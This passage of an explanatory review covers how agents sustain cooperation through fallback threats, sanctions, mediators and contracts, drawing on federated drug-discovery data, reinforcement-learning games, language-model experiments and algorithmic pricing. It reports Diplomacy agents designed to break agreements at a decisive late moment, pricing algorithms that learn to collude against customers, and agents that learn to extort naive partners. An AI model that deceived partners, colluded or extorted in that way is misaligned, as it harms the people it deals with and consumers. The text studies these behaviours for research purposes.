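The companies also measured how many compounds a model could make high-confidence predictions for. An interim study, *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning*, found a median increase of 5.5% over the single-company models, and the review reports a final median of 12%. According to the blog post, most of the additional confident predictions were that a compound would have no effect. These predictions can save a company from testing compounds that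 will not work.

Companies with large amounts of data also benefited, according to *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development*, so the unravelling that Cui and colleagues describe was not inevitable. In their example, the largest dataset contains all the others. But the drug companies had tested largely different things, so even a company with a very large dataset could learn from the rest.

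### What kept the companies cooperating

MELLODDY tested the participation condition but not a fallback threat. To test the no-cheating condition, the companies would also have had to measure how well a company could do by contributing less data while still using the shared trunk. Any punishment they may have agreed on for this played no part in the published results. The participation test was also incomplete because it measured prediction quality but not the costs of taking part or any advantage that rivals gained.

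Oldenhof and colleagues argue that a company that needs a good model itself has no real incentive to sabotage the others by manipulating its training data, because this can reduce its own accuracy more than theirs. This argument does not apply to free riding, where a company saves effort by training on only part of its data, without corrupting any of it.

The privacy protection would also have made free riding hard to detect. When Oldenhof and colleagues examined a single company's update, they could tell with over 90% accuracy whether the company had trained on a given compound. MELLODDY therefore used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of all the updates. This also hides whether any individual update contains little. Zhang and colleagues' threat works only if contributions are visible, so a group that wants both privacy and a credible fallback would need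 some way to verify the amount of data each member used without revealing the data.

Secure aggregation makes exclusion harder as well. A company that finds traces of a compound in the combined update cannot tell whose compound it is, as long as every company takes part in every round. If one company leaves or the others expel it, they may learn something about its data by comparing the updates from before and after its departure. Companies might therefore hesitate to punish a cheating company by excluding it.

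The companies also had other reasons to cooperate, since an outside auditor checked the platform's security and the project had public funding. The project also had a fixed end date, which would have weakened the threat of going back to training alone, so either the companies had little temptation to cheat or something else kept them cooperating.

Newer schemes make the exchange more explicit. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes TuneLab, a platform on which the drug company Eli Lilly gives other companies access to some of its models if they let Lilly train the models on their data. Lilly could in principle withdraw access from a company that stopped contributing. Five companies are also running a pilot called FAITE to find out whether federated learning works for antibodies and other biologic drugs. The companies generate their data on these drugs under different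 conditions and in different formats, so they first have to establish whether a shared model beats training alone.

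## Experiments with agents built to fall back

MELLODDY did not test whether the threat of returning to the baseline stops agents from cheating. Researchers can test this in simulations by pairing agents built to carry out the threat with partners that cooperate, cheat or learn.

The builder of such an agent first has to define cheating. In the hospitals' game, free riding is a single action that the other hospital can see, but in most tasks cooperation is a long sequence of moves, few of which are cooperative or selfish on their own. The agent also needs a baseline policy to fall back to. If it meets its partner only once, it has to detect cheating, punish it and return to cooperation within one game.

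### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

An early solution came from two researchers at Facebook, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), does all its learning before it meets its partner, whereas Foolproof Cooperative Learning learns and punishes at the same time. "Markov" refers to games in which what happens next depends only on the current situation and the players' actions. The agent works as follows:

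1. Before the game, it learns two policies by playing against a copy of itself. In one training run each copy receives only its own rewards, which produces a selfish policy. In the other, each receives the sum of both players' rewards, which produces a cooperative policy.
2. It starts the game by cooperating. After each of the partner's moves, it checks what the cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place.
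3. If the two moves differ, it simulates the game many times from each of them, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average reward is the partner's gain from this departure.
4. It adds up these gains.
5. When the total passes a threshold, it works out how many turns of selfish play would cost the partner more than it gained. It plays the selfish policy for that long, resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

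If the partner has gained 3 points and loses 0.1 points per turn of selfish play compared with cooperation, just over 30 turns would cancel the gain. The agent multiplies the gain by a safety factor greater than 1, so a factor of 2 would extend the punishment to just over 60 turns. A larger factor deters cheating more strongly but makes false alarms more harmful. A higher threshold tolerates more error in the simulations but lets the partner gain more by cheating without being punished.

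Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner who understands the agent does best to cooperate with it if, in every situation,

value of cooperating − value of permanent selfish play > largest gain from one departure / δ,

where both values are the partner's. For the hospitals this becomes (c − b)/(1 − δ) > (d − c)/δ, which is the no-cheating condition for grim trigger. If the threat of permanent selfish play would be enough to deter the partner, then some limited period of it is enough too. The proof assumes exact estimates. It also assumes that the partner can do no better than play selfishly during a punishment, even though cooperation will resume afterwards.

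### Tests in Coins and Pong

In Coins, the grid game that Clifton and Riché later used, each player has an incentive to take coins of the other's colour. Lerer and Peysakhovich also altered the Atari game Pong so that scoring earns a player 1 point and costs the other 2, which means the two players do best together if nobody scores. Selfish training produced players that grabbed every coin and tried to win every point. Cooperative training produced players that collected only their own coins and hit the ball gently back and forth, but a selfish partner could easily exploit them.

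The researchers compared strategies by three measures:

- Self-match is a strategy's score when both players use it.
- Safety is its score against a selfish player, minus what a selfish player scores against another selfish player. A large negative number means that the strategy is easy to exploit.
- Incentive is how much more a partner scores by always cooperating with the strategy than by always playing selfishly.

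| Strategy | Coins: self-match | Coins: safety | Coins: incentive | Pong: self-match | Pong: safety | Pong: incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

In Coins, two amTFT agents scored 63 each, almost as much as two pure cooperators. A partner earned 65 by cooperating with amTFT and only 32 by playing selfishly. That is still far more than the 2 that selfish players earn against each other, because amTFT returns to cooperation after every punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that in an endless game a determined cheat could exploit the agent infinitely often, and suggest making each punishment harsher than the last.

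The Pong results are less clear. The summary lists the partner's incentive to cooperate as 2.5 points, but in the full tournament results a partner gets −4 against amTFT whether it cooperates or plays selfishly. A second paper by the same researchers, using the same trained players, reports amTFT's safety as −5.2 instead of −1. So amTFT limits exploitation in Pong, but it may give the partner little reason to cooperate.

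Grim trigger failed because it switched to selfish play for the rest of the game as soon as the partner made a move that grim trigger's own cooperative policy would not have made. Two cooperative players from different training runs may take different routes to the same coin, and grim trigger counts the unfamiliar route as cheating. If two such players chose the same move 95% of the time, the chance of 50 matching moves in a row would be only 8%. In the Coins tournament, a pure cooperator scored −56 against grim trigger, the same as against a selfish player. amTFT avoids this problem by totaling what the partner gains from deviating. A different route to the same coin adds nothing to that total.

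Lerer and Peysakhovich also paired fixed strategies with a partner that started from scratch and learned to maximise its own score in Coins. The partner learned to exploit a pure cooperator and to grab every coin when paired with a selfish player. Paired with amTFT, it learned to cooperate, and both players scored higher. This is better evidence that the threat works than the tournament results are, because the partner could look for ways to cheat and had no built-in tendency to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to repeat the test in Pong but failed, because the learner would have had to give a lot of weight to distant rewards and their training algorithm was unstable under that setting.

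They admit several other limits. The simulations take a lot of computing during play. A neural network can estimate the partner's gains with less computing, but it has to be accurate even for moves that cooperative players never make, and small errors accumulate over a long game. The agent also needs to see the partner's moves and know its rewards. It defines cooperation as maximising the total score, which suits symmetric games like these two. Stastny and colleagues later showed how badly two amTFT agents can do when they define cooperation differently.

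### Judging a partner by results

In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) proposed an agent for cases where it may be unable to see what its partner does. The agent looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and plays selfishly while the average is below it. The threshold works like the trigger price in Green and Porter's cartel, except that the agent returns to cooperation when its average recovers, not after a fixed time.

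The threshold is slightly below what the agent would earn with a cooperative partner. If the agent would average 10 with a cooperator and 2 with a selfish player, and the leniency setting is 5%, the threshold is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6. In a short game, the agent may earn much less than 10 by chance, even with a cooperative partner. It therefore simulates many cooperative games and replaces the 10 with a figure from the low end of the results, recalculated for each point in the game.

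Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two long-run guarantees. If the partner cooperates, both players eventually earn the cooperative average. If the partner permanently pushes the agent's average below the threshold, the partner earns no more than it would if both players acted selfishly. The second guarantee allows minor cheating, since a partner that keeps the agent's average at 9.7 never triggers the fallback. Both guarantees require that early events don't affect long-run averages.

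A partner can get the agent to forgive it sooner by giving the agent extra reward, which the researchers call "giving flowers to apologize". This works like the penance in Farrell and Maskin's equilibria.

The agents played a game in which two players fish from opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish appear on each side and mature as they swim across. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so both players do best if they let the young ones pass. The agents cooperated with each other and with pure cooperators, and soon stopped selfish players from fully exploiting them.

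The method fails when harm is rare but severe. In a risky version of Pong, a player who concedes a point loses 20 points with a probability of 10% and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is still 2, but if the partner scores six times, there is a 53% chance that the agent has lost nothing so far and sees no reason to punish. In games of 1,000 time steps, this was enough to reverse the incentive:

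| Agent | Pong: self-match | Pong: safety | Pong: incentive | Risky Pong: self-match | Risky Pong: safety | Risky Pong: incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges by own rewards | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

amTFT still deterred selfish play in the risky version because it looks at what a move is expected to bring the partner, whatever happens afterwards. But it did worse when paired with itself, and it needs far more computation. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that a good agent would have to combine both kinds of evidence.

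### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

These experiments involved two players and no communication. Diplomacy, by contrast, is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Before each turn, they can make non-binding agreements in private, and then all reveal their moves at once.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) started with agents that played well but could not communicate, and added two ways of negotiating. In one, a pair of agents could agree not to attack each other on the next turn. In the other, they could agree on the exact moves both would make. The agents simulated the next turn with and without a deal, and looked for deals with a high Nash product. When agreements were binding, negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not communicate.

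The researchers then let some agents break their agreements. A "conditional deviator" makes a deal, assumes the other side will keep it, and picks whichever move is then best for itself. These agents won two to three times as often as honest negotiators.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences, which correspond to the two kinds of punishment in the theory. In the first, a return to the baseline, an agent refuses to negotiate with a deviator for the rest of the game. In the second, sanctioning, the agent pushes the deviator below its baseline by choosing moves that maximise its own chance of winning minus the deviator's, even if this lowers its own chance. Refusing to negotiate greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, but they could still have one when few agents used this defence. Sanctioning worked better. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, a deviator won much less often than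 a sanctioning agent.

A deviator that cheats at every opportunity is easy to punish, so the researchers also built one that keeps its agreements until the immediate gain from cheating is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds to get the highest win rate against six sanctioning agents. The best version kept 99.8% of its non-aggression agreements and won only 1.7% more often than its opponents. With agreements on exact moves, it kept 99.7% and won 1.0% more often.

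When the agent cheated, it did so late, on average at turn 82 in games that lasted 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it cheated. Cheating late is a milder form of the last-period problem. Human players often do the same, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal.

The sanctions are also only a near-equilibrium. Punishing an offender lowers a player's own chance of winning, so each would prefer to leave it to the others, and a population that kept learning might gradually stop sanctioning. Kramár and colleagues kept the agents' underlying policies fixed, so their main experiments could not show how far sanctioning would decline. They suggest that playing repeated games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate. The defences also start only after an agent has broken a deal. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) is about detecting deception during the negotiation.

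### Mediators that agents may refuse

Designers can give the threat to a third party that the agents may choose to use, instead of building it into each agent. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained agents alongside a mediator that acts for any agent that agrees to it, while the others act for themselves.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the mediator can cooperate on behalf of both agents if both have joined, and defect on behalf of the one that joined if only one has. An agent then risks nothing by joining, and a refusal immediately brings back the baseline. This works even in a game played once, because the mediator responds to a refusal before anyone moves. The trained agents almost never cooperated without a mediator. When they had one, each joined at least 96% of the time, and when both joined, the mediator cooperated for them 98% of the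 time.

Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. Suppose three agents can each contribute 1 to a common pot, which is doubled and divided equally among all three. If all contribute, each gains 1. A mediator that only maximises its members' total gain will have its members contribute even if just two agents have joined. Each member then gains 1/3, while the outsider gains 4/3 and so has no reason to join.

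Ivanov and colleagues therefore add two conditions to the mediator's training. The first is the participation condition, and the second, which serves as the no-cheating condition, requires that outsiders do no better than they would by joining. In the example, the mediator can meet the second condition by contributing only 75% of the time when one agent stays out. The outsider's expected payoff is then 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, the same as if it joined. The trained mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time.

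This table gives the agents' average reward, on a scale from 0 if nobody contributes to 1 if everybody does:

| Agents | No mediator | Mediator that maximises its members' total | Mediator trained with both conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The participation condition matters most when agents differ. In another game, mutual defection gives each agent 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, but the second agent can also sacrifice its whole payoff so that the first gets 5. A mediator that maximises the total always chooses the sacrifice, so the second agent refuses to join and both defect. The mediator trained with the conditions chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%. This gave the second agent about 1.2 on average, slightly more than its baseline of 1, and both agents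 joined almost every time.

The length of the commitment also matters. In a game with two steps, cooperation gave one agent −1 in the first step and 2 in the second, compared with 0 in each from defection. This agent joined the first step only 1% of the time when agents could decide separately at each step, but it joined 99% of the time when they had to decide once for both. A longer commitment could likewise keep agents in a CAOS group if an unequal burden evened out over time, though it would not help an agent that loses overall.

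Ivanov and colleagues used deliberately simple games, and their mediator must be trustworthy and able to act for its members. Their conditions cover one agent staying out, but not several leaving together.

### Contracts that agents may veto

A contract can remove the need for punishment by changing the payoffs. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let one agent propose a rule for transferring rewards between agents. If all the others accept, the rule applies automatically for the rest of the game. If any agent refuses, the agents play the original game.

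The two hospitals could sign a contract requiring a hospital that free rides while the other contributes to pay the other 2.5. Free riding on a contributor would then earn 2.5 instead of 5, less than the 3 from contributing. Contributing while the other free rides would also earn 2.5, more than the 1 from free riding too. Each hospital would therefore do better by contributing, whatever the other does. If either vetoes the contract, both free ride and get 1, so both have reason to sign. The discount factor doesn't matter, because the contract makes free riding unprofitable immediately.

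Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can see everything and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. The folk theorem does not guarantee this. But the proposer takes the whole gain, which the researchers acknowledge is unfair. Hospital A, for example, could add a signing fee of just under 2, leaving B with barely more than its baseline of 1 and keeping almost 5 for itself. The researchers also show that the optimality result can fail if more than one agent may propose contracts, because an agent can then use one contract to strengthen its position for when another agent makes an offer.

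The experiments tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight agents. In a game called Cleanup, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to one another. A contract can pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes. In another game, cars block an ambulance that loses 100 points for every step of delay, while each car loses 1. Cars that gave way without payment would be worse off, so no arrangement without payments can meet every participation condition.

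Ordinary training worked in the simpler games but often failed in the more complex ones, because agents judged contracts before they had learned how to behave under them. Christoffersen and colleagues solved this by first training the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then letting them propose, accept and refuse contracts themselves. With this method, agents in the complex games almost always did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise total reward. The exception was a two-agent game with so many apples that the agents had little conflict to resolve.

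The researchers designed the possible contracts by hand for each game, so the agents chose little more than the size of a payment. Because the software transfers rewards automatically, no agent can break a contract. Outside a simulation, a court or some other authority would have to enforce the contracts.

### Tests with language models

Language models can play a new game from its rules without special training, so researchers can now give the same agents different ways to enforce cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a game where each could contribute up to 20 tokens to a common pool. At the start of every round, each agent chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could reward or punish one another. To punish another member, an agent gave up 1 token, and the target lost 3.

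The prompts did not tell the agents what to aim for. Agents running Llama-3.3-70B chose the group with sanctions almost every time and contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in an earlier experiment. Agents running o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, chose that group 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens.

Fear of punishment probably does not explain the success of the cooperative models. People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but Llama agents punished about once for every 17 rewards, and GPT-4o agents almost never punished. The experiment also gave agents new labels in every round, so they could not single out an agent for what it had done in an earlier round. Agents running o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting punished nearly as often as they rewarded, yet they averaged 37 tokens per round, less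 than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly compared several mechanisms, using six models or model settings from 2024 and 2025. They told each agent to maximise its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In some versions, agents played repeatedly, either with the same partner or with changing partners whose record they could see. In others, agents proposed mediators or contracts, voted on them, and could then decline to use the winning proposal.

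Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be a subgame perfect equilibrium under repetition, mediators, contracts and the fuller version of reputation. Each proof uses Friedman's idea of returning to an equilibrium of the original game if anyone deviates. In practice, the mechanisms differed widely. The table uses a scale from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates:

| Mechanism | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after successful models spread |
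| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, own record visible | 0.32 | – |
| Changing partners, record of past partners also visible | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which users switch to the models that earn the most. Without a mechanism, this selection eliminated the little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it made cooperation almost universal, because models that cheated or misunderstood the rules earned less and became rare. GPT-4o, the oldest model, earned only 0.24 with mediators. It sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

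These results are stronger evidence that the threat works than the first column suggests. Under repetition, agents have no mediator or enforceable contract and can rely only on one another's future behaviour, yet the best models sustained nearly full cooperation. The threat may work less well when partners change, because an agent then has to rely on strangers to punish a cheat. The results for reputation were weak, and showing an agent more of those strangers' history made cooperation less common.

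It is less clear whether the models weigh future losses as the theory assumes. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma between 0.7 and 0.9 and found that it made little difference under repetition. But with their payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation at any chance above 0.5, so the theory allows full cooperation at every value they tried. A chance of 0.4 would be a better test, because a selfish agent that understood the game should then defect.

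## Experiments and markets where no threat is built in

Economists have tested people on both sides of the grim-trigger threshold, which the language-model experiments did not do. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the game continued with a known probability of either 1/2 or 3/4, and this probability acts as the discount factor. A student got 50 points for defecting against a cooperator, 12 for cooperating with a defector, and 25 if both defected. Each student got 32, 40 or 48 points if both cooperated, depending on the session.

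The students received no instructions to punish anyone, but either partner could do so by falling back to defection, since partners stayed together for a whole game and saw each other's choices. Students changed partners after each game, and each played between 23 and 77 games.

| Points for mutual cooperation | Chance of another round | Lowest chance at which grim trigger works | How sure a student must be that the partner will cooperate | First-round cooperation |
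| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | cooperating never pays | 10% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 72% | 19% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 38% | 39% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 81% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 27% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 16% | 85% |

The chance of another round falls short of the threshold only in the first row. Cooperation there fell from 29% in the earliest games to about 6% in later ones, so students learned to defect when no threat could make cooperation worthwhile. But meeting the threshold was not enough to make cooperation common. In the second row, the chance is well above the threshold, yet fewer than one in five students started by cooperating.

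### The risk of cooperating first

The threshold formula assumes that the partner is playing grim trigger, but a student facing a stranger can't be sure of this. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 32 points a round and the chance of another round is 3/4. Against a partner who plays grim trigger, cooperating earns an expected 128 points in total and defecting earns 125. Against a partner who always defects, a student who starts by cooperating gets 87 points instead of the 100 from defecting throughout. The student can gain 3 points or lose 13, so cooperating makes sense only if the partner is at least 81% likely to be playing grim trigger. When mutual cooperation earns 48 points a round, the possible gain rises to 67 points and the required likelihood falls to 16%.

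This measure predicts the students' behaviour better than the threshold does, though not perfectly. Even in the three treatments where a 50% chance of a cooperative partner would justify cooperating, cooperation ended lower than it began in three of nine sessions.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) finds the same pattern in pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers. By the seventh game, 49% of people cooperated in the first round if cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 14% if it could not. Two of the treatments had a 7/8 chance of another round, and the minimum chance needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium was similar in both, at 0.25 and 0.33. They differed more in how much a cooperator lost by meeting a defector, relative to the gain from mutual cooperation. When the loss was a third of the gain, 86% of people cooperated,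 and when it was three and a half times the gain, about a third did.

People also need experience before the chance of future rounds affects their choices much. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first game. By their fifteenth game, the same change increases it from 20% to 81%. An experiment that lets people play only one game would therefore greatly understate the effect of the threat.

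To find out how people punish, Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted six strategies to the later games in the 2011 experiment. Always defecting and tit-for-tat together accounted for 80% of the data, but grim trigger's share was not statistically significant. People seem to prefer a fallback they can reverse. However, the games lasted only two to four rounds on average, and grim trigger and tit-for-tat look identical against someone who always defects, so the two are hard to tell apart in these data.

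### Algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Firms that compete on price face a similar dilemma because each can gain by undercutting the others. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied whether software can solve this dilemma without instructions to collude. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) describes the 2020 paper as a foundational demonstration.

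Calvano and colleagues let independent Q-learning algorithms set prices in a repeated market. The algorithms each maximised only their own profit, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price. Its rival retaliated for a while, then both gradually returned to high prices. This looks like one of Green and Porter's price wars, except that nobody had programmed a trigger price or agreed on a punishment.

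High prices alone do not prove that algorithms have learned to punish. Koulouris and Campajola cite work by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which algorithms charge high prices because they explore too little, or stop exploring too soon, to discover that undercutting is profitable.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, show how this can happen even when punishment is impossible. Their Q-learning agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent can pay a cost to give the other a larger benefit. The agents remember nothing about earlier rounds, so they cannot react to cheating. Defecting always pays more, yet the agents can settle into cooperating most of the time if their exploration rate is below

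1 − √(cost/benefit).

If the benefit is four times the cost, any exploration rate below 50% is low enough. While both agents favour cooperation, they rarely try defecting, so their estimates of its value rise slowly. Once the estimates are high enough, both agents switch to defecting and their payoffs collapse. Because they now defect most of the time, their estimates quickly fall to reflect the payoff from mutual defection rather than from defecting alone, and both return to cooperation.

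Agents can also learn real threats. When Geng and colleagues let agents remember the previous round, two cooperative strategies could be stable. One is grim trigger. The other is win-stay, lose-shift, in which an agent cooperates if both made the same choice in the last round and defects if they made different choices. Under this second strategy, after one agent cheats, both defect for a round and then resume cooperating.

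Win-stay, lose-shift punishes more mildly than grim trigger, so it requires more patience. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, grim trigger needs a discount factor above 1/3, while win-stay, lose-shift needs one above 1/2. Even so, the agents reliably learned win-stay, lose-shift in the simulations, whereas grim trigger becomes unstable when agents are very patient and explore little. Tit-for-tat, which many people seem to use, is not stable for these learners, because an agent facing it does better by always cooperating or always defecting than by retaliating in turn.

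### Which equilibrium learning selects

Charging the competitive price forever is also an equilibrium, so it is not obvious why algorithms would end up colluding. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) offer an explanation for one family of learning algorithms.

In their model, each firm has a belief about how the others respond to recent events and plays a near-best response to that belief. From time to time, it tests the belief against what the others have done. If the belief fails, the firm draws a new one at random. If it passes, the firm usually keeps it but occasionally draws a new one anyway, and does so more often when it expects to earn less. For example, a firm that expects a payoff of 1 might draw a new belief after 1% of successful tests, while a firm that expects 2 might do so after only 0.01%.

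The firm with the lowest payoff is therefore the most likely to disrupt an arrangement, so arrangements last longest when that firm does as well as possible. Wang and Wu prove that as exploration and testing errors become very rare, the firms spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest payoff. If one firm explores more than another at the same payoff, the selected equilibria shift in favour of the firm that explores more.

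They apply this to firms that choose how much to produce. The proof needs only one equilibrium in which every firm earns more than under competition, and it constructs one with a temporary fallback. As in Green and Porter's cartel, the firms return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods, but here they do so whenever the public record shows a deviation. Any further deviation restarts the count.

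Since such an equilibrium exists, learning cannot settle on one that is much worse for the lowest earner. Wang and Wu conclude that collusion is inevitable if firms are patient, remember enough periods and monitor one another accurately, and the learning parameters are suitable. The profits of identical firms can come close to those of a monopoly. A longer memory never lowers the lowest earner's expected payoff in the selected equilibrium.

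The claim that collusion is "inevitable" applies only to this kind of learning. The firms must know how the market works, start and end their learning phases together, and repeatedly restart the game to collect data. The number of possible histories also grows quickly as the firms remember more past rounds. The theorem describes the very long run, so it does not show that ordinary pricing software would collude within the lifetime of a real market.

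### Forcing one trader to deviate

Koulouris and Campajola looked for punishment in a trading game. Two agents each have 100 units of the same asset to sell within ten periods. Every sale lowers the price for both, so together they do best if each sells 10 units per period. But each has an incentive to sell early, before the other pushes the price down. Each agent sees the price and its own past trades, but not the other's trades.

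The researchers trained ten pairs for 40,000 episodes each. In every pair, both agents ended up with lower selling costs than in the Nash equilibrium, although they did not match the best joint result. To test whether a threat kept them there, Koulouris and Campajola did the following:

1. They trained a new agent against a fixed copy of the average selling schedule, to find a deviation that pays when nobody responds.
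2. They forced one of the original agents to make the first trade of that deviation, then let it return to its own policy.
3. They compared its costs when the other agent responded and when the other agent stuck to its usual schedule.

The other agent responded by selling slightly more in periods 2 to 5 and less later. The increase was about a tenth of a unit or less per period, but it lowered the price while the deviator still had most of its units to sell. In all 10,000 comparisons, the deviator lost more from this response than it had gained by deviating. However, the comparisons used ten pairs of agents, and the price had almost no random variation, so repeats with the same pair were nearly identical and the effective sample is much smaller.

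The agents had explored enough to try trades on both sides of the Nash equilibrium in each period, which makes insufficient exploration a less likely explanation. But the response is harder to interpret as a credible threat, because it barely changed the responding agent's own costs compared with ignoring the deviation, and a different schedule would have earned that agent more while hurting the deviator less. Koulouris and Campajola treat this as a sign of punishment. However, each agent was trained to maximize only its reward within the episode, so a fully trained agent would have chosen the more profitable schedule. The response may therefore be a result of incomplete learning, even if it deters deviation. The test also covered only one deviation, in the first period.

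Removing the threat would test more directly whether it matters. Koulouris and Campajola describe a method by Sivachandran and Paleja that penalises pricing agents for changing their behaviour in response to past events and trains them on artificial examples of deviations that go unpunished. Agents trained this way retaliated less and colluded less, which suggests that retaliation helped sustain the collusion.

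### Petrol stations and their customers

Researchers studying real markets usually cannot force a firm to cut its price. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues examined German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

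This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since better predictions of demand should also have helped stations without competitors. But it does not show whether a threat was involved. The stations had a fallback available, since they could have lowered their prices in response to a rival's cut, but the researchers did not observe the algorithms. The software may have learned to punish price cuts, explored too little to discover that they were profitable, or followed a rule that its developers wrote.

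Drivers paid the higher margins, whatever the explanation. A threat that gets hospitals to share their results can benefit both patients and hospitals, but the same threat between sellers benefits the sellers at their customers' expense. In the trading game, the agents' restraint also keeps the price up for whoever buys the asset. If an experiment measures only the agents' payoffs, all of these cases count as successful cooperation.

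### Agents that learn how others learn

In the trading game, an agent's response could change what its opponent learned for later episodes, but the training method did not reward the agent for this effect. Learning-aware agents take this effect into account, and Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied how doing so can lead to cooperation.

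The first experiment used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player that defects alone gets 2 and the other gets −1. A "naive" learner improves its policy after each batch of games without considering how its partner learns. A learning-aware agent maximises its total reward over many such batches, so it can gain by changing what its partner learns.

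Against naive learners, learning-aware agents learned extortion, even if they had started by always defecting. An extortionist makes cooperation worthwhile for its partner but keeps most of the gain. For example, it might cooperate with a probability of

- 0.8 after both cooperated;
- 0.5 after it alone defected;
- 0.3 after its partner alone defected;
- 0 after both defected.

A partner that always cooperates with this extortionist averages 0.43 per round, while the extortionist averages 1.29. If the partner always defects, the extortionist soon does too, and both get 0 from then on. A naive learner therefore learns to cooperate on unfair terms. The extortionist uses the baseline as a threat, although nobody built that threat into it.

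Two extortionists who meet end up with a payoff of 0, because neither will cooperate again once both have defected. When Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents against each other after they had learned to extort, both became cooperative. Agents also learned to cooperate in mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents, including agents that started by always defecting. The learning-aware agents had a reason to stop defecting unconditionally when they faced naive learners, and to stop extorting when they faced each other.

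A group of only learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. These agents no longer had partners whose learning they could observe, so they could not discover that rewarding cooperation makes a partner cooperate more. Cooperation in these experiments thus depended on having agents that were easy to exploit.

If a naive agent updates its policy after a batch of many games, a single move in one game has only a small effect on what it learns, but that effect carries over to every game in the next batch. Training methods that ignored this led the whole group to defect. Meulemans and colleagues' method adds up these small effects across the batch.

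They also tested a two-player version of Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. A player can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while, so players can punish each other directly as well as stop cleaning. Agents trained with the new method divided the cleaning more fairly, zapped each other less and earned more than those trained with earlier methods. The new agents still exploited naive partners by getting them to do more of the cleaning.

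### Language models that stopped sharing

Cooperation can also disappear during training. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained groups of four language-model agents, all copies of the same small model, to solve problems together. In one task, each agent received a private number between 1 and 99, and the group succeeded if any member submitted a correctly sorted list of all four numbers. The agents could message one another at any time.

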